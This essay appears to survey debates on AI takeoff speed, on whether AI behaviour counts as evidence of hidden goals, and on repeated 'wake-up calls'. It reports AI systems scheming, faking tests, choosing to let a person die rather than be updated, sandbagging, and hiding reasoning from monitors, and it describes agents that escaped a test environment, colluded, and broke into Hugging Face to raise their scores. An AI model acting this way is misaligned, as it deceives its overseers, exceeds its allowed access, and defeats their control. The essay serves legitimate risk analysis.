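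If METR is right about the cause, a feedback loop has started in which better models do more of the research that produces better models. Cotra (2026), who is at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimated how much work the AI must be doing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on computing power and methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Testing ideas also takes computing power. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, the boost to labor has to be the square of the boost to methods, or four to nine times. Good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra settled on a rough figure of ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

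This is still much slower than FOOM. At double speed, the past year produced about two years of progress at the old rate. Fitting ten years of old progress into two weeks would take a pace about 260 times the old one. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, which would be extremely fast, but developers would still have months to see it coming. People are also still part of the loop, and a timeline in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts agents that can build and train models themselves at "20XX?".

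Yudkowsky raised the question of whether the loop will speed itself up with his comparison to a nuclear reactor. Davidson (2026) examined each link in the loop in *Updates from METR report*. He now thinks that better models add much more research labor than he used to believe. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still cap the pace at several times today's. METR saw no significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of several potential ones. Davidson concluded, "It could still go either way."

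The new evidence helps Yudkowsky less than it might seem to, because Christiano's slow takeoff also ends in extremely rapid growth. It is more of a problem for Barnett and colleagues. If models improve twice as fast and developers find and repair faults no faster than before, developers get half as many rounds of repair before models reach a given level of capability.

### The jump that could still come

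Byrnes thinks everyone who extrapolates from language models is watching the wrong technology. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he wrote of the old scenario, "It's still what I believe," while acknowledging that most safety researchers consider it either extremely unlikely or already refuted.

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI that learns the way a brain does. He thinks that imitating human writing made language models useful quickly but also limits how capable they can become. A brain-like AI would start from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. He expects that reaching human level would be hard, but that going further would take little extra work. He guessed that going from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. One gaming graphics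 card might be enough to train a human-level system. He doesn't think the jump requires self-improvement, because an AI good enough at AI research to improve itself would already be superb at everything else.

He doubts that the developers will release any version before the superintelligent one. If he is right, the intermediate stages will exist but hardly anyone will see them, and Barnett and colleagues' cycle of releasing and patching would never begin.

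A common reply is that people usually get a bad version of a technology before a good one. Among the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader hoped that such systems would "learn badly before they learn well", which would give people some warning. Another pointed out that several rival designs now match the transformer without clearly beating it, and took this as a sign that no simple secret remains. Someone else answered that those designs might share the same limitation. Byrnes admitted that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened years earlier, though he offered wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. His main answer is that a slow takeoff needs a bottleneck that is slow to remove, and he can't see what it would be.

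One commenter thought the enormous investment in AI was evidence favoring gradual progress over a sudden jump by about two to one. That would lower a 50 percent estimate of a sudden jump to 33 percent, but a 90 percent estimate only to 82 percent, so someone already confident in a jump can accept the evidence and change their estimate only slightly.

METR's findings count against one of Byrnes's predictions. He expected language models to remain ordinary research aids, like programming tools, but they now seem to account for most of a doubling in the pace of progress. His central claim, that language models will never become superintelligent, is still open. He was writing about brain-like AI before ChatGPT came out, so he didn't introduce the idea to rescue a failed forecast.

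### Who changed their minds about speed

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, announced its change of view most clearly. Less than three months before METR published its findings, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that METR's findings implied a speed-up of about 1.7 times. They said their model had been wrong, looked for the reasons, and now expect faster progress than before. Davidson and Cotra also announced that they had shifted toward expecting faster progress.

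Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported only minor changes, having made the major ones earlier. He was surprised that so many others, including METR's own team, were surprised. Byrnes added a note to his essay in July 2026 that extends his case without retracting any of it.

Yudkowsky's 2025 concession covered only the human range of ability. He hasn't given up on a later jump, so the charge that he dropped the premise is only partly true. He and Soares also didn't invent the first-try argument after the jump failed to appear. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay about smiling faces already described a machine that pleases its programmers while it is weak and acts against them once it is strong, which could happen whether its abilities grow quickly or slowly. But in late 2008 he was also defending a sudden jump, or FOOM, against Hanson, whereas he and Soares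 now use an analogy about dragons to imply that the speed of the rise makes no difference to the outcome. The analogy is weak support for that claim because its dragons are unfriendly from the start.

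## The charge that no behavior of an AI could count against the argument

The owner of those dragons would learn nothing from years of good behavior, because unfriendly dragons would also behave well until they were big enough to win. Critics say that Yudkowsky and Soares reason about AI in the same way. If nothing an AI does could count against the argument for catastrophe, its defenders can't have moved their goalposts because they never set any, which the critics consider worse than moving them.

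In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the philosopher John Danaher complained that the argument lets its proponents explain away an AI's good behavior. Ten years later, Barnett and colleagues added that Yudkowsky and Soares accept bad behavior as confirmation, so no behavior could count against their argument.

### The treacherous turn and the problem of evil

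Danaher began with an old argument against the existence of God, which holds that a good and all-powerful God would not allow suffering that serves no purpose. In one well-known example, a deer suffers in a forest fire with nobody around to see it. The suffering seems pointless, so the atheist concludes that it probably is. Skeptical theists reject that inference because they think people understand very little of reality or morality, so God could have a good reason that nobody can see.

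Danaher found the same reasoning in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that good behavior through many trials in a sealed test environment would not show that an AI was safe to release, because an unfriendly AI, if it was intelligent enough, would behave well in order to get out. He called its later change of behavior the *treacherous turn*. Such an AI might also fail hard tests on purpose to look weak, or disguise its thoughts if it suspected that programmers were monitoring them. It might let them shut it down if it expected them to build a replacement with similar goals. In Danaher's view, Bostrom and the skeptical theists both refuse to infer how things are from how they seem, because they believe a much greater mind may be at work.

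Danaher was sympathetic to the case for worry and wanted to "debug" it. But he thought the treacherous turn implied that if an AI can hide its abilities, IBM's quiz-playing Watson or Google's self-driving car might already be biding its time. You could call that absurd and set the idea aside, as people set aside David Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. Or you could take it seriously, in which case you should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already turned. Danaher found both responses uncomfortable and didn't choose between them. He asked both camps to settle how plausible a scenario has to be before it should worry anyone.

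That was a fair request, and reasoning about probability largely meets it. The possibility of a treacherous turn shows only that a bad AI might pass a test. How often it would pass depends on how clever it is. Nobody had reason to think that Watson could plan a long deception, so its good behavior was good evidence that it was harmless. The same behavior is weaker evidence when the system can plan and knows people are testing it. Danaher himself noticed a reason to be more skeptical about AI than about God. If God made everything, then everything people see is a clue to God's intentions, whereas testers see an AI only in situations they have contrived.

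### The coworker's cookies

Barnett and colleagues were responding to the page *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote there that many goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role, and that most of them would end badly if a powerful AI pursued them hard.

Barnett and colleagues answered that the same argument could be made about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be a kindness or a plot to poison everyone, and most of the possible goals that involve sharing cookies aren't generous. But without specific evidence of a plot, the poison theory is implausible. They think the same is true of AIs, which behave well every day with millions of people, often in situations that never came up in training.

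The analogy depends more on starting assumptions than on evidence. A poisoner would bring cookies too, so the cookies are almost no evidence against poison. You eat them because you know from long experience of people that hardly any coworkers are poisoners. Nobody has that kind of experience with very capable AIs, so Barnett and colleagues can't assume an equally low starting estimate for them without arguing for it.

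The coworker also hasn't been trained with rewards for every friendly remark, a difference that Yudkowsky and Soares stress. When an AI insists that it is friendly, they say, "that's just not very much evidence", because its developers trained it until it said so. If your coworker's contract paid a bonus for every batch of cookies, you could infer less about their generosity from the cookies. You still wouldn't have a reason to suspect poison, and here Barnett and colleagues have a point. If you discount the AI's friendliness, you are left not knowing its motives, and Yudkowsky and Soares need other arguments to conclude that disaster is nearly certain.

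Barnett and colleagues also compared the book's method to theology, by which they meant more than that it was wrong or sounded religious. They would not call belief in a flat Earth theological, because it starts from something people can see. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares build long chains of reasoning about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, explain them through parables, and conclude that the world will end. When new evidence seems to challenge the theory, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the theory always allowed for such evidence. Barnett and colleagues say the result is the same whether the two are reinterpreting their old claims or made claims too vague to fail. But only reinterpreting a clear claim after it has failed would be goalpost moving, and the fault in the old MIRI essays on human values is mostly vagueness.

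### Six incidents

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite the behavior of real systems. They believe that training gives an AI a tangle of strange drives, which happen to produce helpful behavior in ordinary conditions and something else in unusual ones. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they list six cases that "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts":

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed in tests. It lied about its goals, faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware.
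- Nine of ten models, from several companies, chose in a scenario invented by Anthropic to let a person die rather than undergo an update, or at least acted out that choice.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on hard programming tasks by faking tests. One user reported that it apologized when caught, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
- Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler".
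- ChatGPT began flattering its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots fed users' delusions, in cases that ended in psychosis or suicide.

Barnett and colleagues replied that all of these behaviors are "distinctly human, not alien", since Hitler was a real person and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They concluded that the list is better evidence that AIs have human drives than that they have alien ones. They added that such behavior is rare, and that people who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AIs that are morally similar to humans. They gave little weight to jailbreaks, the odd prompts that get a model to break its rules, because they see no reason to expect a superintelligence to operate in an environment of inputs chosen to make it fail.

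On the same page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give stranger examples than these six. Two chatbots left to talk to each other may drift into gibberish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing the video game Minecraft, kept walling other players into a small box to protect them. Barnett and colleagues don't discuss the stranger examples.

Both sides infer what drives an AI from how its behavior looks. Developers train language models on human writing, so a model's misbehavior, such as writing a blackmail note, will usually look human whatever drives it. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence for human drives, and the six cases are weak evidence for alien ones for the same reason. If "alien" covers any behavior that the makers didn't intend, then every fault confirms the theory, and Barnett and colleagues are right to complain. The cases are much better evidence against the other view that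 Yudkowsky and Soares were attacking, that it's easy to make AIs nice.

Whether an AI's preferences would be alien may also matter less than either side supposes. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Barnett and colleagues' essay also appeared, one commenter called the alien preferences a red herring. The commenter argued that people want different things, and that a single person who became superintelligent would be dangerous too, probably for selfish reasons.

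### Counting evidence in both directions

In a well-known 2007 essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky explained why evidence can't count in only one direction. He described witch trials in which anything the accused woman said or did was treated as proof against her. People at any one trial heard only half of the reasoning, so they could miss the contradiction. He objected that "you can't have it both ways", as a matter of probability theory and not just of fairness. If seeing something would make you more confident, failing to see it must make you less confident.

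Let *H* be the hypothesis that an AI has hidden bad goals, and let *G* be good behavior in a test. *P*(*H*|*G*) is the probability of *H* once you have seen *G*. Then

*P*(*H*) = *P*(*H*|*G*) × *P*(*G*) + *P*(*H*|not *G*) × *P*(not *G*).

Your estimate before a test should equal the average of the two estimates you might have afterward, weighted by how likely you are to end up with each. If they differ, you already know which way you will change your mind on average, so you should have changed it already.

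Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that an AI has hidden bad goals. An AI with such goals would pass your test 90 percent of the time, because it usually hides them. An AI without them would pass 98 percent of the time, because it would still make occasional mistakes. If you tested 1,000 AIs, half of them with bad goals, 450 of the bad ones and 490 of the good ones would pass. Bad AIs would account for 450 of the 940 passes, so a pass lowers your estimate from 50 percent to about 48. They would also account for 50 of the 60 failures, so a failure raises your estimate to about 83 percent. The average of the two estimates, weighted by how often each result occurs, is still 50 percent.

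It is logically consistent for a risk advocate to be alarmed by one bad incident and only slightly reassured by one good test. According to LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a small chance of strong evidence in one direction has to balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other. But the advocate has to give good behavior some weight. Someone who starts at 50 percent, and would go to 83 after a failure but stay at 50 after a pass, expects before the test to end up at 52 on average, which contradicts their starting figure.

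Small updates can also add up. If each test were independent of the others, ten passes in a row would bring the estimate down to about 30 percent. Tests of the same AI aren't independent, though, because an AI that hides its goals well once will probably do so again. Suppose half of the bad AIs are careless and pass 82 percent of the time, while the other half are careful and pass 98 percent of the time, like the good ones. The average for bad AIs is still 90 percent. Enough passes will rule out the careless ones, and the estimate will fall toward 33 percent. It will never go below that, because careful bad AIs pass these tests as often as good ones do.

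Yudkowsky and Barnett disagree largely about how often a weak AI with bad goals would reveal them. In the table, the 50 percent starting estimate and the 98 percent pass rate for good AIs stay fixed, and only the pass rate for bad AIs varies.

| How often an AI with bad goals passes | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 98 percent (it hides them perfectly) | 50 percent | 50 percent |
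| 90 percent (it usually hides them) | 48 percent | 83 percent |
| 40 percent (testers often catch it) | 29 percent | 97 percent |

Barnett and colleagues reason as if the last row were right. They say that if Yudkowsky and Soares's theory were true, we would most naturally expect to catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that in late 2025 this rarely if ever happened. In the 40 percent case, a single pass is already substantial good news. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that today's AIs might have strange drives but no such plot yet, so there would be nothing to catch.

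The first row is awkward for anyone who relies on the treacherous turn. If a bad AI would behave exactly like a good one, neither good nor bad behavior is evidence of which kind it is. An advocate who dismisses good conduct because a schemer would fake it perfectly can't then cite a failed test as a sign of scheming.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares can say in reply

Yudkowsky and Soares called language models "noisy sources of evidence", which means they give good behavior little weight rather than none, and the rules of probability allow that. They also wrote that the theory of alien drives allows for AIs that usually help their users. That is true, but an observation can fit a theory and still be more likely if the theory is false.

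Yudkowsky and Soares's best answer to the charge is a sentence that Barnett and colleagues don't quote. They write that "we need to look at the edge cases" to tell an AI that deeply wants to help from one whose odd drives merely line up with helpfulness. An AI could in principle pass that test. But then the edge cases in which AIs behave well have to count too, and Yudkowsky and Soares list only failures. Some good behavior appeared in the same tests. One of the ten models did not choose to let the person die. Anthropic reported that extreme actions were rare and hard to provoke in the finished Claude Opus 4, though still more common than in its earlier models. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this, but they don't say how far it should lower anyone's estimate.

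*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, also denies that an AI that acts nice 95 percent of the time is probably 95 percent nice. Language models switch easily between characters, and *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* argues that the machinery that picks which character to show is what matters, not the character users usually meet.

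In March 2024 Yudkowsky made the general point with a parable, *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*. A spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money, tells people to ignore elaborate theories and look at the data, which show that everyone who invested has received 144 percent of their money back after two years. The record is real, but an honest fund and a fraud would both produce it, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The parable is a good answer to anyone who thinks a clean record is conclusive. But it doesn't show that AI resembles a fraud, and it's a slightly awkward choice for someone accused of having an untestable theory, since an auditor can expose a Ponzi scheme by checking the accounts.

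Other defenders object to the demand for data. A commenter replying to Barnett and colleagues argued that some dangers will appear only in very capable systems, so it is silly to answer a logical argument about the future by saying that there's no empirical evidence. That's partly right, since people plan for plenty of things that haven't happened yet. But the argument depends on its premises, and one of them is that training gives AIs drives that their makers didn't choose. Experiments on today's models provide direct evidence about that premise.

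### Carlsmith's position

Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AIs built with current methods have strange motives, and the prospect of relying on such AIs once they are smarter than people alarms him. But he also thinks that people who worry about alignment often try to "have the evidence both ways". His example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that declared its love for a reporter in 2023. Many people took Sydney as evidence that alignment is hard, but did not take the scarcity of similar cases since then as evidence that it is easier than they had feared. Carlsmith said in a December 2025 talk that this was probably "counter to Bayesianism". He worked at Anthropic by then but was speaking for himself.

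He allowed one consistent defense, which is that you learn nothing from any of these incidents and mention them only to illustrate your view. Yudkowsky and Soares can't easily use it, because they presented their six cases as a point in favor of their theory and against its rival.

Carlsmith counted evidence on both sides. He showed a transcript in which an AI was considering whether to cheat on a task, and its private reasoning kept returning to phrases like "they parted illusions". He thought it reasonable to get the impression of an alien mind that might betray you. But when AIs had deceived people or resisted shutdown, they had mostly done so for reasons that people can follow. They were trying to finish a task, be helpful, prevent harm or stay in character, or perhaps they had come to value survival for itself. He had not yet seen a worrying case of an AI going rogue for a strange long-term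 goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

Even if an AI's motives are alien, Carlsmith argued, they are not necessarily deadly. Image-recognition programs are alien in a sense, since they can label a carefully altered picture of a gorilla as a school bus. But they still sort ordinary photographs reliably, including many unlike the ones they trained on. Similarly, an AI might follow something slightly different from honesty, which Carlsmith called "schmonesty", and still refuse to lie whenever it matters. Strange motives imply odd behavior somewhere, but a catastrophe requires a specific kind, an attempt to seize power in a situation where it could succeed.

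Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike those in its training. Carlsmith thinks developers might be able to avoid this by training and testing each AI at the level of intelligence it will have when they use it. As he acknowledged, the comparison with image recognition gives no reassurance about scheming, because an image program isn't trying to mislead anyone about how it will behave later.

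### What people can test now

Researchers can test the theory of alien drives today if they write down their predictions first. They can train a model in one set of situations and see how it behaves in very different ones. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that current methods train only "nice surface behavior", faults that developers have patched should keep coming back in unfamiliar settings. If Barnett and colleagues are right, the patches should usually hold there too. Carlsmith adds that developers should keep some of these tests out of training, because a model that has practiced a test may pass it without having the motives it was meant to check for.

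Researchers can also test the claim that an AI with bad goals would usually hide them. They can train a model to have a secret goal, then see how often testers who haven't been told the goal discover it. That would replace the 90 percent in the example with a measured number, at least for the kinds of goals researchers know how to plant.

No behavioral test can reveal an AI's goals if it hides them perfectly. Researchers might still find them by examining the network's internal calculations. Bostrom thought that even this could fail against a clever enough AI, except perhaps in the brief period after it first thinks of deceiving people and before it learns to conceal such thoughts. Anyone who holds this version of the argument has to support it with other reasons to expect bad goals, because the AI's behavior, good or bad, is not evidence for or against it.

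Some claims concern only superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that lessons from language models may stop applying once AIs redesign themselves or someone invents a new kind of AI, and no current experiment can check that. But if the warning is right, it also weakens Barnett and colleagues' case, which relies on the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 continuing in much more powerful systems. A forecast of disaster and a forecast that developers will fix problems as they go could predict the same observations until quite late, in which case good behavior by today's AIs would not favor either one.

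## New AI results repeatedly called the decisive wake-up call

Risk advocates who find an AI's good behavior only slightly reassuring often treat a surprising result or an alarming incident as important news. Critics complain that there is always another wake-up call, and that advocates present each one as decisive.

Calling a result a wake-up call can mean that it is evidence of danger, that the public or governments will now react, or that they should. People often mean all three at once. But the forecast that people will react can be wrong many times without weakening the evidence of danger.

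### The fire alarm essay

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) explained why he expected people to react too late. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Each person tries to look calm while checking whether others are worried, and so sees only people who look calm.

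An observer who kept predicting that the next group would get up would have been wrong about most groups, but smoke would still have been a good sign of fire.

Yudkowsky argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, would have no fire alarm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, and he couldn't remember a single one in his life that had turned out to be for a real fire. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected there to be signs that AGI was coming, the equivalent of smoke, but thought they were "always going to be arguable".

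Yudkowsky's main example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Some people had said they expected to see this shortly before the end. He thought AlphaGo showed that fairly general methods went further than he had expected, and said it had changed his mind significantly. But he couldn't disprove the argument that Go had simply turned out to be easy, as chess had. He called AlphaGo and a couple of other results "maybe/maybe-not shots across the bow".

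Yudkowsky didn't expect experts to do better than the public. At a conference where most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One named a test of common sense on which AI scored 50 to 60 percent, and did not expect it to reach 80 or 90. A few months later, researchers made a breakthrough on that test but did not reach 80 percent. Yudkowsky concluded that people who felt sure AGI was decades away had no list of things they expected not to see.

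He also doubted that a disaster would help. Under what he called the law of continued failure, a country careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit password will not become careful after thieves steal a hundred million passwords, because a country able to learn that lesson would not have made the mistake.

One reader replied that fire alarms also work because people have practiced responding to them since childhood, so perhaps people could practice for AI. Another suggested asking AI researchers to name their personal fire alarms in advance. A third had already listed some, including AI winning at Go, and became far more worried when that happened, as someone should when a sign they named in advance appears.

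Yudkowsky got at least one thing wrong. He treated an AI that seems smart in conversation as "actually being an AGI already", so he didn't think skeptics could meet one and still have years left to argue. A later commenter asked what to make of ChatGPT, which did seem smart in conversation. Bensinger later acknowledged the same surprise about language.

The essay is about signs that AGI is near, not whether AI is dangerous. The online explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* reserves "warning shot" for something like an AI trying to break out of a lab. A fire alarm would be more like an AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI has since won that medal, and has also mastered chess and Go, without any such agreement.

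### From Go to GPT-4 and the 2025 tests

Yudkowsky later said AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 were evidence for his theory of how AI would develop. He wasn't predicting that anyone would react to them, and his essay gave him reason to expect they wouldn't.

The release of GPT-4 prompted more than a thousand people to sign an open letter in March 2023 asking for a pause in AI development. One of them was Marcus, whom the release had alarmed, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). About two months later he declined to sign a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He asked why anyone who really believed in that risk was working on the technology. Marcus wanted governments and companies to act, but he rejected the main reason that risk advocates gave.

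In 2024, Alexander listed danger signs that hardly anybody minded, and claimed that the evidence had arrived without the expected reaction. The following year, Yudkowsky and Soares offered their six cases of misbehavior as evidence for their theory.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that someone had attacked its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack. During a test of their hacking skills, the models had left the test environment, broken into Hugging Face, and taken material that raised their scores. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, called the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing.

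Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, told Booth that the break-in was "an important wake-up call" about loss of control and security at AI companies. He asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. An anonymous OpenAI employee agreed that it looked like a big warning shot to outsiders, but said that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while".

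OpenAI also called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the company published its account on August 26. METR's investigation, published the same day, found that more than 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been in contact with each other, and that more than 700 of them took part in the attack.

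Other experts disputed what the incident showed. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who denied that the AI had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that it had basically cheated. Cris Thomas, a security specialist whom Muncaster quoted, blamed the people who had designed the experiment and kept it running. Both were reacting to headlines about a rebellious machine, but an AI that cheats to reach an assigned goal is close to what Bostrom and Soares had warned about. Woodward and Thomas gave good reasons to doubt that the agents wanted power for its own sake, but no reason to think that a more capable system would cheat less.

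Reactions to the break-in also went in opposite directions, even though everyone could agree that it was a warning. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) reported on July 29 that employees of AI companies had petitioned governments to slow the race. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described an opposing campaign, in which Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter urging the US government not to ban models that anyone can download, and dozens of companies formed an alliance to build open tools for cyberdefense. Safety advocates worried that downloadable models would soon be able to do the same damage, while the companies wanted defenders to have them. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered one letter calling for control over the pace of AI development and another defending open models.

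New laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report safety incidents, but only if they risk causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in, and that the governor signed a weaker one after companies lobbied.

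In late September *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible, but the employees were right about the danger. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quoted the report and called it "exactly the nightmare I have been warning about for the last three years".

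| Date | Result | Speaker and words | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AlphaGo | Yudkowsky: "maybe/maybe-not shots across the bow" | Evidence, with doubts |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Yudkowsky: closer to his view than to Hanson's | Evidence |
| By 2023 | GPT-3 | Yudkowsky: proved him right about generality | Evidence |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Marcus and other signers: pause | People ought to act |
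| 2024 | Misbehavior in tests | Alexander: would have alarmed people in 2010 | Evidence, and nobody reacted |
| September 2025 | Six cases of misbehavior | Yudkowsky and Soares: what their theory predicts | Evidence |
| July 24, 2026 | Hugging Face break-in | Hobbhahn, quoted by Booth: "an important wake-up call" | Evidence, and people ought to act |
| August 26, 2026 | Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI, quoted by Muncaster: "warning shot" | Evidence, and people ought to act |
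| September 29, 2026 | OpenAI's ignored warnings | Marcus: "exactly the nightmare" | People ought to act |

Nobody in the table called a result decisive. Yudkowsky appears four times, but he said in 2017 that nothing short of AGI would settle the matter. Marcus appears twice, and he is a skeptic about extinction. The strongest wording before September 2026 is Hobbhahn's "important", and a warning shot by definition comes before the real danger. Other advocates may have used stronger language, but to support the charge, a critic has to say who did, and about what. Critics have a stronger case that alarms have been frequent, since the table covers only nine years and leaves out a great deal.

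### Coxon's resignation and Marcus's reply

The largest public reaction of 2026 followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. On September 8, he announced on X that he was leaving after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

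Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted his concession that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. On September 12, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that the heads of both companies wanted a slowdown and that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public.

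Coxon reported what his colleagues believed and presented no new experiment. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball pointed out that warnings like Coxon's were "nothing new", since Bostrom had published a book of them in 2014. Ball guessed that Coxon might have been the final straw after a long period of growing unease. If so, the size of the reaction is a poor guide to how much evidence arrived that week.

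The episode fits some parts of Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay better than others. He wrote that any general panic would come by coincidence and have little to do with how close AGI was, and a resignation fits that description better than a research result would. He was also right that people would keep arguing. But he predicted that before the end nobody would be able to discuss AGI as imminent "without fear of looking stupid or frightened". By September 2026 a senior researcher could give odds of human extinction under his own name and keep his job, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton could call those odds "not unreasonable" on the BBC. The fear of looking foolish persists, but it is much weaker than Yudkowsky expected.

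Two days after the resignation, Marcus (2026) responded in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* to a CNN interview in which Coxon had said that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus defended Coxon against people who were lying about his career. He accepted Coxon's account of what people at the two companies think and agreed that the companies were guilty of hubris, but he doubted that skill at building AI made anyone an expert on how the world would respond to it.

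Marcus's main objection was that nobody had explained how a superintelligent machine with bad motives would manage to kill everyone. He considered the attempt in Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best so far, but still weak. He also said that advocates know nothing about how wars work, even though their scenario is a war between people and machines.

Some of Marcus's objections answer a stronger claim than the one Coxon made. Marcus's headline denies that AI *is going to* kill everyone by 2030, while Coxon had said that people building it think it *could*. Coxon also said in the same round of interviews that people don't have to worry about AI wiping out the world yet, according to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026). Marcus's request for a mechanism is fair, but the lack of one only lowers the odds. Someone could accept all his objections and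 still think a 1 percent chance of extinction is worth a lot of effort to avoid.

Marcus also argued that a decade of alarm had made the AI companies richer and more powerful. Whenever advocates say that AI will kill everyone, he wrote, venture capitalists "toss in billions more." If he is right, the warnings backfired because investors took them as advertisements for a powerful technology. But investors also had rising revenue and rapid technical progress to go on, so the increase in investment after the warnings doesn't show that the warnings caused it.

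### Whether repeated alarms wear out trust

In October 2026, *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) applied Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf to AI. Jones complained that technology executives had been announcing unimaginable risks for years, that journalists repeated their round numbers without asking for evidence, and that "increasingly the public do not know what to believe". When a new catastrophe is announced, people can't tell whether it is real or whether a company is about to sell shares.

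Jones, too, worries that rogue AI systems could build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and he thinks exaggeration distracts from those dangers. His concern about exaggeration is plausible, but his evidence is poor. He counts Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam and Elon Musk's forecast of a man on Mars as false alarms, though neither was a warning and neither man was speaking for AI safety researchers. He also lists loss of control among the fears that have not come to pass, although he was writing eleven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. He gives no measurement of trust, and the one survey figure he cites, that 89 percent of the public support regulating AI, does not suggest that people have stopped listening.

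Other critics blame something besides repetition. Ball thought the public and the press had been too ready to believe Coxon because the industry had trained them for years to regard its engineers as geniuses. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, blamed tone. He accepted that safety researchers are sincere, but thought Hubinger had announced possible extinction like "a fun little factoid". Most people who believed such a thing would be out of their minds with fear, he wrote, so a calm, carefully qualified post makes people doubt that the writer means it. The two accounts conflict, and the response to Coxon fits Ball's better, at least for a few weeks in September.

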